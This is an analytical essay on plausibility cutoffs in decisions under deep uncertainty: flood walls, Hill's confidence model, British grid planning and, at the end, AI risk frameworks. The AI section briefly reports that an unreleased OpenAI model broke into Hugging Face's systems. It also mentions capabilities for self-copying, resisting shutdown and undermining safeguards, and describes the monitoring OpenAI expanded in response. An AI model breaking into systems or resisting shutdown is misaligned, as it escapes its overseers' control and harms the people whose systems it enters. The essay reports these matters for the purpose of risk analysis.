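Smith grades abnormality in whole numbers that follow the same rules as Spohn's ranks, so "A or B" is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. This solves the division problem. "Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?" (Lundgren and Stefánsson 2023) describes Smith's example of a house with a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos, split equally between two types. If the cutoff is 1 in 15,000, a buyer must consider asbestos but may ignore each type, because each has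 only a 1 in 20,000 chance. With a cutoff based on abnormality, a buyer who must consider asbestos must also consider at least one of its types.

The same rule makes accumulation harder to handle, as it does for Spohn's ranks, because the town may exclude fifty abnormal floods even if it is likely that at least one of them will happen. Lundgren and Stefánsson also point out that an illness may need special explanation and still be common. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence, so a tick bite or a rash can mean that a patient must consider Lyme disease.

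Lundgren and Stefánsson disagree with Smith about radon, a radioactive gas that some building materials release. They say that extreme levels are the most abnormal as well as the most dangerous, so Smith's cutoff would remove the worst cases. Smith answers that a high level needs no special explanation merely because most levels are low, though it would need one if tests had cleared the material. His answer is reasonable for radon, but it causes a problem for minimax regret. A record surge at the far end of ordinary weather may also need no special explanation, however improbable it is, so the cutoff would not exclude it. Smith can give the surge little weight because he then calculates expected utility using probabilities, whereas minimax regret would count it in full.

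Another objection applies to every cutoff that ignores some futures completely. If two playground paints are identical except that one slightly raises the cancer risk for children with a very rare condition, an analyst who ignores that risk must rank them equally. Smith would use the ignored possibilities to break ties, as the town could when deciding whether to add a free drain to its low wall. But this works only for exact ties. If the drain cost 0.01, the town would refuse it, even though at a 0.9 per cent chance of a deluge it would save 0.09 on average.

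Using abnormality also leaves the cutoff abrupt, since a flood with an abnormality of 2 may count in full while one with an abnormality of 3 doesn't count at all. Avoiding probabilities therefore solves only the division problem.

### Hill's confidence approach

The best-developed answer comes from Brian Hill, a decision theorist at HEC Paris, who makes the cutoff depend on the stakes. In *Confidence and decision* (2013), he describes a governor who must decide whether to allow a factory near some maize fields. Experts don't fully agree, but the governor takes one in 100,000 as a fair upper limit on the chance that the factory's fumes will reach the crops, and he approves it. The project falls through, and someone proposes growing genetically modified maize on the site instead. Its pollen is as likely to reach the fields as the fumes were, but the possible gains and losses are a thousand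 times larger. The governor now hesitates, because he isn't sure enough of the estimate to risk that much on it.

If he minimised expected cost, or applied any of the earlier rules to a fixed credal set, he would have to treat the two projects alike, because multiplying every cost by a thousand doesn't change which option is best. Hill thinks his hesitation is reasonable. Hill's principle is that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a belief needs before it may play a role in the decision.

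Hill represents confidence by a series of nested credal sets. The smallest contains the distributions that best fit the experts' opinions. A larger set rules out less, so the experts can be more confident in whatever is true of all its members. The decision maker specifies how large a set each level of stakes requires, using a function that Hill calls the cautiousness coefficient. They then apply one of the usual decision rules to the set that matches the stakes of the decision.

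Suppose the town's engineers have medium confidence that the chance of a deluge is between 10 and 30 per cent, but high confidence only that it is between 5 and 70 per cent. The town needs one wall for itself and another for a car park by the beach. The same deluge threatens both, and every cost for the car park is a thousandth of the corresponding cost for the town. The table uses distribution-by-distribution regret, in thousands for the car park and millions for the town.

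| Decision | Confidence required | Range for the deluge | Largest regret, low wall | Largest regret, high wall | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car park | Medium | 10–30% | 0 | 28 | Low |
| Town | High | 5–70% | 44 | 34 | High |

Worst-case expected cost and scenario-by-scenario regret lead to the same choices.

This approach avoids the division problem, because splitting the deluge into twenty versions doesn't change their combined probability under any distribution. The probabilities of separate causes of flooding add up in the same way. The approach can also be less abrupt. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, suggests using entropy neighbourhoods of every radius, with the radius depending on the stakes (detection-error probabilities would set it by the amount of data). The range then widens gradually, and the town switches from one wall to the other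 where their largest regrets are equal.

As Hill expects, larger sets make people more cautious when they minimise worst-case expected cost, but they can make people less cautious when they minimise distribution-by-distribution regret. If the medium-confidence range were 30 to 50 per cent and the high-confidence range 0 to 60 per cent, the midpoint would fall from 40 to 30 per cent as the stakes rose. The town would then build a higher wall to protect the car park than to protect itself. A town that wants more protection when more is at stake should therefore use a different rule.

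### Confidence in climate assessments

Hill would also have experts provide the nested sets of probabilities and policymakers choose between them. In his example, Ann and Bob have the same nested sets for an urn of black and white balls that nobody has sampled. With a billion dollars at stake, Ann allows for any chance of black from 0 to 100 per cent, while Bob considers only 25 to 75 per cent. They agree about the evidence and differ only in how willing they are to rely on beliefs they hold with limited confidence. With an ordinary credal set, nobody can tell whether a narrow range reflects good evidence or a bold analyst.

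In *Climate Change Assessments*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill apply this to the IPCC, which attaches confidence levels to its probability ranges. Its fifth assessment reported with medium confidence that climate sensitivity had at most a 10 per cent chance of exceeding 6°C. The IPCC gave no corresponding figure for high confidence, so Bradley and colleagues use 20 per cent as an illustration consistent with its published findings. A planner with little at stake could then use the 10 per cent limit, and one building a major sea defence could use the 20 per cent one.

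Bradley and colleagues recommend that the IPCC report the same quantity at more than one confidence level where the evidence allows. When IPCC authors choose a single level, they decide how to trade precision against confidence, and that choice depends partly on what readers have at stake. Bradley and colleagues would consult policymakers about it at the start of an assessment. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill 2025) quotes figures from the IPCC's 2021 report, which still follow the older practice of giving each range a single confidence level. The report put climate sensitivity very likely below 5°C with medium confidence, and likely between 2.5 and 4°C with high confidence.

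### Who sets the stakes and the sets

The sets can be arbitrary too. If the engineers' high-confidence range ended at 60 per cent instead of 70, the low wall's largest regret would fall to 32 and the town would build the low wall. Bradley and colleagues concede that one group's "high confidence" may not mean the same as another's, and say the approach needs a common scale, like the standard metre. Until there is one, officials who demand high confidence can't know what standard they are asking for.

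The model also combines confidence in a questionable way. If experts are highly confident in each of ten probability statements, the model implies that they are highly confident in all ten together, although the chance that at least one is wrong may be considerable. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that some people may find such implications implausible.

*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* criticises a later version of their proposal, arguing that the IPCC couldn't implement it coherently and that it might mislead readers. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, defend it as a gradual way to make the IPCC's language more consistent and more useful for decisions.

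Someone must also decide how much is at stake. Bradley and colleagues note that for climate policy, the answer should reflect the interests of people in many places and at different times, which makes it a political question. The answer also depends on what counts as one decision. If a county approves a thousand beach car parks separately, each has low stakes and gets a low wall. If it approves them as a single programme, as much is at stake as with the town's wall, so they all get high walls. Small risks are no longer excluded because they are considered one at a time, but risks can still be excluded when a large decision is split into small ones.

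In his 2013 model, Hill measures the stakes of an option by the worst consequence it could have. Suppose a resident proposes adding a flood to the list that would cost 10,000 behind either wall. The regrets stay the same because the cost doesn't depend on the wall, but the stakes rise sharply, and the town may have to use a larger set. A town that cares about regret could measure the stakes by the largest regret instead, since Hill's approach allows other measures. But the largest regret also depends on which floods are on the list, so the town needs a plausibility cutoff before it can work out how much is at stake.

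## Judging likelihood after the analysis instead of before it

The town could also run the analysis on a very wide list of floods, find out which ones determine the choice of wall, and only then ask how likely those floods are. In the original example the deluge determines the choice, and the high wall is cheaper on average if the deluge has a chance of at least one third. The engineers then have to say only whether the chance is above or below one third. If their estimates are 5, 10 and 20 per cent, they differ by a factor of four, but the low wall is cheaper on all three. If their estimates run from 20 to 50 per cent, they still can't agree on a wall, but they know they have to settle whether the chance of the deluge is above one third.

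### Robust Decision Making

The best-known method of this kind is Robust Decision Making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND. Analysts start with some candidate policies and a computer model, give each uncertain quantity in the model a range, and run every policy with hundreds or thousands of combinations of values. They then look for the conditions under which a policy does badly, often with a statistical search that describes those conditions in a few words, such as "low rainfall and fast population growth". They may redesign the policy to cope better and run it again. Decision-makers judge likelihood at the end, when they consider whether the remaining bad conditions are likely enough to justify a different policy.

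Suppose nobody knows how much flood damage the town would suffer over the life of the low wall. That wall costs 30 plus the damage, and the high wall costs 70 and prevents all of it. An analyst tries every amount of damage from 0 to 200 and finds that the low wall is the wrong choice whenever the damage exceeds 40. If she treats all amounts below 40 as equally likely, and likewise all amounts above it, the average damage is 20 in the lower group and 120 in the upper one. With a probability q that the damage exceeds 40, the low wall's expected cost is

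30 + 20(1 − q) + 120q = 50 + 100q,

which is more than 70 when q is above 20 per cent. The council then has to decide whether it believes that damage above 40 is at least that likely.

Robalino and Lempert worked in this way in their 2000 study of whether a government should rely on a carbon tax alone or combine it with technology subsidies. Their model simulated an economy whose members want different things from a technology and learn about it from one another. They gave no probabilities to their 1,611 combinations of values, and found that a tax combined with subsidies did better than a tax alone under a wide range of conditions, particularly when early users of a technology make it more attractive to those who follow. A minister who prefers the tax alone can therefore see that she has to believe, roughly, that early users bring few such benefits.

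All 1,611 combinations came from ranges that Robalino and Lempert considered plausible, so this method starts with a cutoff too. The cutoff can be loose, but it still affects the answer. If the analyst in the sea wall example had tested damage only up to 60, the average in the upper group would have been 50 instead of 120.

| Highest damage tested | Low wall is wrong when damage exceeds | Share of the range where it is wrong | Probability of such damage that justifies the high wall |
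|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 80% | 20% |
| 60 | 40 | 33% | 67% |

The threshold is 40 for any range that includes 40. But the range does affect the probability that the council has to consider, which more than triples when the analyst leaves out the worst damage.

Researchers have found the same problem in real applications. In *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?*, Quinn, Hadjimichael and colleagues (2020) studied part of the Colorado River basin, where hundreds of rights holders compete for water. They used four sets of futures: variations on recent conditions, climate projections, reconstructions of the distant past, and a range wide enough to cover the other three. The most important factors and the ranking of water users by robustness both differed between the sets. In *Impact of Uncertainty Parameter Distribution on Robust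 Decision Making Outcomes for Climate Change Adaptation under Deep Uncertainty*, Reis and Shortridge (2020) point out that analysts have to choose bounds and distributions for their samples even when they don't want to base the decision on probabilities.

A range that is too wide does less harm here than one that is too narrow, because the council can still dismiss a far-fetched flood at the end. If nobody ran a flood through the model, the council has no results to reconsider.

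### Nineteen scenarios for one winter

British electricity planning is the fullest test of judging likelihood after the analysis, because its planners have used minimax regret for real decisions for more than ten years and published much of their reasoning. In its 2015 capacity report, National Grid advised the government on how much generating capacity to secure for the winter of 2019–20. The planners put the cost of unmet demand at £17,000 per megawatt-hour and the cost of capacity at £49 per kilowatt per year, so an extra kilowatt was worth having if the country would need it for about three hours a year. They described all 19 of their scenarios as credible.

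The minimax regret answer was 47.8 gigawatts. Two minor variants determined it, as expected from Anderson and Zachary's theorem about extreme scenarios.

A planner who minimised expected cost over only those two scenarios would also have chosen 47.8 gigawatts if she had given them probabilities of 0.68 and 0.32. With equal weights on all 19 scenarios, she would have chosen 48.0. The extra 0.2 gigawatts would cost about £10 million a year at the planners' price for capacity, which is small for a national electricity system.

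This agreement is weak evidence for the rule, though. In *CSNP*, a note on planning methods for the electricity system operator, Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025) observe that the capacity calculation gives a weighted average of what the most optimistic and most pessimistic scenarios require. They suspect that planners might choose those two scenarios because they produce a reasonable-looking answer. If so, the planners' sense of what is reasonable determines the result, and the rule adds little.

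Zachary's model of protection helps to explain the weights. In that model, minimax regret gives the same answer as minimising expected cost when the average value of b, the expected damage with no protection, is (b₂ − b₁)/(ln b₂ − ln b₁). If the more dangerous scenario has probability p, the average is b₁ + p(b₂ − b₁). Setting the two equal and writing r for b₂/b₁ gives

p = 1/ln r − 1/(r − 1).

| How many times as dangerous the worse scenario is (r) | Its implied probability (p) |
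|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 |

The model therefore gives weights of 0.68 and 0.32 when one scenario is about ten times as dangerous as the other. The implied probability of the worse scenario falls very slowly as that scenario becomes more extreme. If someone adds a winter a million times as dangerous as the mildest one, the planners will buy as much capacity as if that winter had a 7 per cent chance. Calculating the implied probability is useful because few people would accept that figure if they saw it.

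### The regulator objects to one scenario

The operator also used minimax regret to recommend new power lines and other reinforcements to the transmission network, usually with four scenarios. When the network can't carry all the power that generators want to send, the operator pays some of them to produce less and others elsewhere to produce more. The regret from building too little comes from these payments, which tend to rise faster as congestion grows, while the regret from building too much can't exceed what the reinforcement costs. A scenario with heavy congestion can therefore easily determine the recommendation.

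In September 2016 the energy regulator, Ofgem, asked the operator to review its method. Ofgem feared that a scenario called Gone Green would lead to "false positives", meaning reinforcements that the operator recommended too early or that would go partly unused. The operator, then part of National Grid and now a public body called the National Energy System Operator (NESO), replied in March 2017 with its *Network Options Assessment Methodology Review*.

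The operator defended Gone Green as credible because it was the only scenario in which Britain met its 2050 emissions target. That is a reason to plan for the scenario, but it is weak evidence that the scenario was likely, since governments often miss their targets.

The operator kept minimax regret and gave several reasons for not assigning probabilities to the scenarios. A gas shipper would probably think a low-carbon future less likely than an offshore wind developer would, even if both were honest. Changing a single probability could change which project was recommended, and because the number was subjective, abuse would be hard to detect. The operator also shared Zachary's objection to assigning probabilities to undecided government policies.

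It also rejected giving the two extreme scenarios less weight. Reducing both weights by a similar amount would leave the answer the same, and reducing them a lot would let other scenarios take their place. Running thousands of futures, as users of Robust Decision Making do, would have been difficult because one simulation took about 50 minutes. Running 1,611 of them one after another would have taken eight weeks.

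The operator instead made two additions, both of which bring in likelihood after the calculation. The first was a set of implied scenario weights. In NESO's example, one option is worth 2 in scenario A and 4 in scenario B, and the other is worth 5 and 3. The largest regrets are 3 and 1, so minimax regret picks the second option. If A has probability p, the second option is also at least as good on average when

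5p + 3(1 − p) ≥ 2p + 4(1 − p),

which means that p is at least one quarter. If the planners think A is much less likely than that, they have reason to question the recommendation.

The second addition was a committee of the operator's senior staff, which the operator compared to the committee that sets interest rates at the Bank of England. It would review close cases and could decide them by majority vote, with a non-voting observer from Ofgem. It was meant to ensure that investments were not "driven by unlikely events we would not wish to guard against". Members were to be roughly neutral towards risk and recommend whatever they thought best on the balance of probabilities.

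Judging likelihood after the analysis comes close to giving up minimax regret for the cases that reach the committee. Suppose the town's rule recommends the high wall, and a committee overrides it whenever the members put the chance of a deluge below one third. The town then builds whichever wall has the lower expected cost under the committee's probabilities. The members don't have to write those probabilities down or agree on a single figure, which suits a public body that fears accusations of bias. But outsiders would find it easier to check a published number than the committee's unwritten judgment.

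### Implied weights with three scenarios

Implied weights are harder to interpret with more than two scenarios. National Grid ESO's *Network Options Assessment Methodology* (2021) gives an example with two reinforcements, each of which the operator can start now or delay for a year. The table shows the net benefit of each plan in millions of pounds.

| Plan | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C | Largest regret |
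|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start both | 200 | 98 | 135 | 15 |
| Start the first only | 149 | 100 | 145 | 51 |
| Start the second only | 98 | 65 | 140 | 102 |
| Delay both | 47 | 68 | 150 | 153 |

Starting both minimises the maximum regret. National Grid ESO considers only scenarios A and C, which largely decide the result. It calculates that starting both is better on average than starting the first alone if the probability of A is at least 16 per cent, and better than delaying both if it is at least 9 per cent.

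But the 16 per cent is A's share of the combined probability of A and C, and a committee could easily mistake it for the probability of A itself. Suppose the members give A 10 per cent, B 60 per cent and C 30 per cent. They may conclude that A falls short of 16 per cent and that the operator should start only the first reinforcement. Yet the expected benefit is £119.3 million for starting both and £118.4 million for starting the first alone. If C has no chance, A needs a probability of only about 4 per cent for starting both to have the higher expected benefit.

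### Weighted regret

The operator and the University of Melbourne also developed a method called least worst weighted regret, which multiplies the regret in each scenario by a weight before finding the largest. The operator starts with a weight of one quarter on each of its four scenarios, then tries other combinations and records which plan has the smallest maximum weighted regret under each. It adopted the method in 2021, after a trial in the previous year's assessment, to aid the committee's discussions.

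National Grid ESO introduces the method by wrongly stating that the ordinary rule "assumes that each scenario is equally likely to occur". When the town could also build a medium wall for 45, that wall had the smallest maximum regret, but the high wall would have been cheaper on average if the deluge and the dry future had been equally likely. Giving every regret the same weight doesn't give every scenario the same probability, because the rule never adds the regrets up.

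Weighted regret has the same limitation. Suppose the town fears a river flood as well as the deluge, and the two would cost the same as each other whichever wall the town builds. The dry future has a weight of 0.6 and each flood has a weight of 0.2.

| | Low wall | High wall | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weighted regret | 16 | 24 | Low |
| Expected cost, with the weights as probabilities | 78 | 70 | High |

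If the analyst combines the two floods into one scenario with a weight of 0.4, the low wall's largest weighted regret doubles to 32 and the town builds the high wall. The choice therefore again depends on how the analyst splits a catastrophe into variants, a problem that ordinary minimax regret avoids.

Dent and colleagues say they can find no way to interpret the weights as probabilities and no scientific basis for the method. The second complaint is a little too strong, because Halpern and Leung derived a rule with the same form from axioms. But they didn't treat their weights as ordinary probabilities either, so their work doesn't support the operator's use of weighted regret to explore "the effect of varying the probabilities". Dent and colleagues add that in the capacity calculation, lowering the weights of the extreme scenarios doesn't change the answer until those scenarios drop out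 altogether. The answer is then the ordinary minimax regret answer for the remaining scenarios, so changing the weights has the same effect as a plausibility cutoff.

### The 2025 recommendation

By 2025 NESO was preparing a new Centralised Strategic Network Plan (CSNP), and it commissioned a study of how to choose between investments. The Energy Networks Association explains that NESO was moving from several scenarios to a single near-term pathway, and that minimax regret might not suit planning for only one future or building ahead of demand.

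*CSNP* (Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025), the main report of that study, recommended replacing minimax regret with robust Bayesian analysis. The analyst gives each scenario a probability, finds the option with the lowest expected cost, and repeats the calculation with many other sets of probabilities. An option is robust if it is best or close to best under all the plausible sets. The team scored four methods against criteria such as transparency and the handling of uncertainty, with weights based on a workshop and seven survey responses from NESO. Robust Bayesian analysis came first and minimax regret second.

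Palmer and colleagues complain that the results of minimax regret depend on the exact scenarios in ways that are hard to foresee, and that the rule is too risk-averse for a network that must grow quickly. Ofgem had worried in 2016 that the rule would lead to too much building. The complaint about risk aversion and Ofgem's worry can both be right, because the rule's caution depends on which scenarios are included. Including a very congested scenario can lead to a lot of building, and leaving it out may lead to too little.

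Dent and colleagues, the Edinburgh members of the team, go further and call the objectivity of minimax regret "illusory". They regard Bayesian analysis as, in principle, the only scientifically rational approach, which the defenders of credal sets would dispute. Dent and colleagues accept that deep uncertainty can call for other methods, but they think NESO doesn't need them because it understands its possible futures well enough and has few enough options. The operator took a different view in 2017, writing that some of the uncertainty about future energy use was impossible to measure.

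### Two worked examples

Palmer and colleagues tested both methods on figures from an earlier network plan. The figures covered four scenarios and five possible reinforcements, A to E, which could be combined in 32 ways. Under minimax regret, the best choice was to build all five, with a largest regret of £1.5 million. The team then tried many sets of probabilities for the scenarios. Building all five had the lowest expected cost in 99.4 per cent of the sets, and building only A, B and C was best in nearly all the rest.

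In the sets where building all five was not the best choice, the scenario labelled CT had a probability below 10 per cent. A planner who is sure that CT has at least a 10 per cent chance can therefore choose to build all five without estimating the other probabilities. Even in the sets where another plan was better, building all five cost at most £0.05 million more than the best plan.

For the second example, the team raised the cost of building all five in one scenario, labelled FS, by £10 million, or 0.04 per cent.

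| | Original costs | One cost 0.04% higher |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret picks | ABCDE | ABCE |
| Most often best across the sampled probabilities | ABCDE, 99.4% | ABCE, 57% |
| Second most often best | ABC, 0.6% | ABCDE, 43% |

The tiny change in cost changed both the minimax regret choice and the most frequent winner under robust Bayesian analysis, so the new method is not much steadier in that respect. Its advantage is that the 57 to 43 split shows the planner that the choice is close, whereas minimax regret gives only the new winner and its regrets. The team also found that if the planner is confident that FS has a probability of at least 40 per cent, ABCE's share rises to 84 per cent.

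But the split doesn't measure how much is at stake. If £10 million is 0.04 per cent of the cost, the whole cost is about £25 billion. Expected regret never exceeded about £8 million for ABCE or about £10 million for ABCDE, so the planner could pick either plan and expect to lose very little. A split of 99 to 1 could be much more worrying if the 1 per cent included a disaster. Palmer and colleagues list the regrets beside the percentages, and planners would do well to look at the regrets first.

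### What the percentages measure

The percentages also depend on how the analyst samples the probabilities. Palmer and colleagues let each of the four probabilities range from 0 to 1, but the four must add up to 1. An analyst could treat all sets that add up to 1 as equally likely, or she could draw four random numbers between 0 and 1 and divide each by their total, which produces fewer lopsided sets.

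| Share of samples in which | All sets equally likely | Four random numbers, rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| CT has a probability below 10% | 27% | 17% |
| FS has a probability above 40% | 22% | 14% |

The 0.6 per cent in the first example would probably change with the sampling method, because building all five reinforcements lost only when CT was below 10 per cent. The split of 57 to 43 would probably change too, since it depends on how often the samples give FS a high probability. Neither sampling method is more correct than the other.

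Palmer and colleagues suggest that NESO could tell ministers and the public that it has, for example, "90% confidence in this being the best option". This would be misleading, because the figure is a share of the sets of probabilities that a computer tried. It is a degree of confidence only for someone who assigns second-order probabilities to those sets. Both ways of sampling give each scenario an average probability of one quarter, so by Savage's argument, anyone who takes the percentages literally should give the four scenarios equal weight and would not need the other samples.

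The points at which the best plan changes don't depend on the sampling, so a committee can discuss whether CT has at least a 10 per cent chance without knowing how often the computer tried lower values. Robust Bayesian analysis is more useful when analysts report these points, and it then gives planners much the same information as Robust Decision Making.

Every sample also divides all the probability among the same four scenarios, so none allows for a fifth. Dent and colleagues recommend varying the list of scenarios and the costs as well as the probabilities. The worked examples change one cost but not the list.

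### What the operator has adopted since

NESO did not switch methods immediately. Its *Options Assessments* (2025), issued in March for an interim network plan, still uses minimax regret to decide which reinforcements are urgent. It keeps weighted regret as a test and repeats the claim that the ordinary rule treats the scenarios as equally likely. Ofgem (2026) has approved a methodology for the interim plan.

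NESO's *Centralised Strategic Network Plan Methodology* (April 2026) sets out the method for the full plan. Its chapter on choosing an electricity network mentions neither minimax regret nor robust Bayesian analysis. NESO will assemble a range of possible networks, keep those that perform best economically, and rank them by their effects on the environment and communities and by how easy they would be to build and run. A cost-benefit analysis of the shortlist will then help identify the preferred network.

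NESO will do all this for a single future, the pathway chosen in a separate national plan for where to put power stations and other energy infrastructure. It may test the shortlisted or chosen network against other pathways if the plan's governing bodies think that appropriate. After choosing a network, it will also stress-test it against conditions such as a hot spell that raises demand while reducing how much power the lines can carry.

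With only one scenario, the cheapest option has no regret and there are no implied probabilities to examine. The same would be true if the town designed its wall for the dry future and tested it against a deluge only if the council asked. NESO's approach is easier to justify than the town's would be, because the government can endorse the pathway and help bring it about, whereas no council can bring about a dry future. Still, governments change their plans, and the network is supposed to last for decades. The optional tests won't show whether another network would have been better unless NESO compares several networks in each pathway.

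NESO will still assess gas investments against all its pathways. It will judge security of supply on the pathway with the highest gas demand, even if Britain would miss its climate target under it. In 2017 the operator defended Gone Green because that scenario met the target.

Ofgem's *CSNP Methodology Approval Decision* (2026) accepted the new method on 15 April, and Ofgem's *Approval of NESO's CSNP Methodology* attaches two conditions requiring further detail. There are no results yet. According to Ofgem's *Direction to NESO on CSNP publication timing*, NESO asked to publish the first plan by 15 December 2028, about a year later than first intended.

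The Panel of Technical Experts (2026), which reviews the annual advice on generating capacity for the government, reports that NESO still uses minimax regret in that advice but has added a risk premium to the results since 2025. The panel supports the premium, though it calls it ad hoc. It says NESO needs the premium because it now relies more on simulations of random risks and includes fewer scenarios and variants in the regret calculation. Planners now have to decide how much capacity to add for extreme scenarios they no longer include, whereas before they had to ask whether those scenarios were too unlikely.

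## Plausibility cutoffs in AI risk analysis

Unlike electricity planners, who can compare next winter with earlier ones, people who plan for advanced AI have few past cases to go on. Their preparations therefore depend heavily on which dangers and futures they list. The lists described below are risk filters that companies use to decide which dangers to test for and governments use to try out policies. None of them is used in formal minimax regret calculations, which are rare in AI policy. But a minister who checks a policy against five futures and worries about the worst result is doing something similar, and she will overlook a danger that isn't on the list.

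### OpenAI's causal pathway

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI closely tracks an AI capability only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI calls a risk plausible if it is "possible to identify a causal pathway for a severe harm". A harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A harm is net new if nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools of about 2021.

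This is a test of mechanism, the third of the five senses of "plausible" distinguished earlier. It has no minimum likelihood, so a harm with a one-in-a-million chance passes if someone can describe how it would happen. OpenAI considers likelihood later, when it judges whether its safeguards are good enough.

Requiring that a risk be measurable excludes more risks. OpenAI gives less scrutiny to several capabilities partly because nobody can yet measure them rigorously or describe the threat well enough. These capabilities include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its ability to undermine its safeguards. The US National Assessment made a similar choice when it left out climate models whose runs weren't ready. The lack of a test is a practical reason for delay, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small.

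Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's framework covers only specific, named and measurable threats. The 2023 version provided for "unknown unknowns", but OpenAI now relies on revising the framework once a new danger becomes known. His objection is strongest for dangers that could do great harm before OpenAI could revise the framework. General precautions such as secure computers and close monitoring can still protect against dangers that nobody has named.

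OpenAI uses a different test, which treats a threshold for dangerous capability as crossed until someone shows otherwise. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an unreleased model, Astra. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The test resembles Betz's policy of keeping every scenario that nobody has refuted.

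In this case the caution proved justified. OpenAI raised the alarm on 7 August, and its *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September the company believed the model met the threshold. Meanwhile, another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company responded to the two events by pausing one kind of training for two weeks, keeping its largest planned run on hold, and widening its monitoring. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is now rewriting the framework.

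### The EU's list of systemic risks

The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by the consultancy Emergo by UL, defines systemic risk partly by "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on such things as public health and safety. To foresee a harm, someone must have an idea of how it could happen. The word "reasonably" seems to exclude harms that are merely conceivable, but the definition gives no probability.

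Companies can use the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives two ways for a risk to get onto a company's list. One way is to be among the four risks that are always on it: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company can't leave any of these out, even if it thinks the harm is unlikely. The criterion for these four is agreement among the experts who drafted the code.

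For other risks, the company starts from broad types, including threats to fundamental rights and to society's well-being, according to the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025). The company lists the risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic", examines their nature and sources, and decides which to keep. CSET, an American research centre, describes the official order as identifying risks first and estimating their likelihood and severity afterwards. But Samwald and colleagues also tell companies to use the probability and severity of harm to resolve doubts about the risk types, so likelihood can affect which risks are listed.

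They add a precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess, under which companies should extrapolate current trends in research and adoption. Companies must also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any so far, and they may give a range of dates or a probability distribution.

OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet these rules and a Californian law. It covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", including any single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for three of the EU's four named risks, and says its approach to the fourth, manipulation, is still at an early stage. It therefore uses something closer to a likelihood test in this document and a mechanism test in its other one.

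### Government scenarios for 2030

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from Britain's Government Office for Science, describes five futures for officials to test policies against. The office developed the method in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it. Each had two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The organisers removed the "implausible or incoherent" ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

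The organisers thus used plausibility to shorten the list, but the final vote was about usefulness. They excluded estimates of likelihood from the 2026 report, but still had to judge how far each uncertainty could plausibly go by 2030. Even in their slowest scenario, AI becomes much more capable than it was in 2026. In their fastest, AI does not surpass human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks until 2029.

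In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) keep a wider range of four scenarios, in which progress stalls at about the level of late 2025, slows, continues or accelerates. They assign no probabilities, and they keep all four because the evidence is "insufficient to discount any of the scenarios". They interviewed nine experts, who mostly expected progress to slow or continue but thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. AI has advanced a great deal since October 2025, when their evidence ends, so progress could now stall only at a higher level.

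The top of their range depends on the assumption that each doubling in the length of software tasks AI can complete takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. That length had been doubling every seven months. From October 2025 to mid-2030, a steady seven-month doubling would multiply it by 256. In the accelerating scenario, about 15 doublings fit into the same period and multiply it by roughly 40,000. Minimax regret is most sensitive to the ends of a range, so analysts who used these scenarios would need to examine the 10 per cent assumption closely.

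| Source | What gets a danger or future onto the list | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, tracked capabilities | An identifiable causal pathway, plus four other criteria | Mechanism |
| OpenAI, capability thresholds | Nobody can rule out that the model has crossed it | Possibility |
| OpenAI, legal framework | The risk is foreseeable and material | Mechanism and some likelihood |
| EU code, four named risks | The drafters named it | Expert agreement |
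| EU code, other risks | The company judges that it could be systemic | Mechanism, with likelihood in doubtful cases |
| British scenarios | Coherent and plausible, then chosen by vote | Expert agreement |
| OECD scenarios | The evidence can't discount it | Possibility, checked with experts |

### How forecasts about AI have fared

Replacing these tests with a probability threshold requires forecasters who can recognise an unlikely event. A tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 provides some evidence on whether forecasters can do this (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, 2023). The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on shorter-term questions. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, where they tried to persuade one another.

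In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the institute compared the forecasts with what had happened by mid-2025. The table gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to four results that AI then achieved. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY test mathematics, general knowledge and the comprehension of long texts.

| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
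|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The actual top score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The actual top score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The actual top score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

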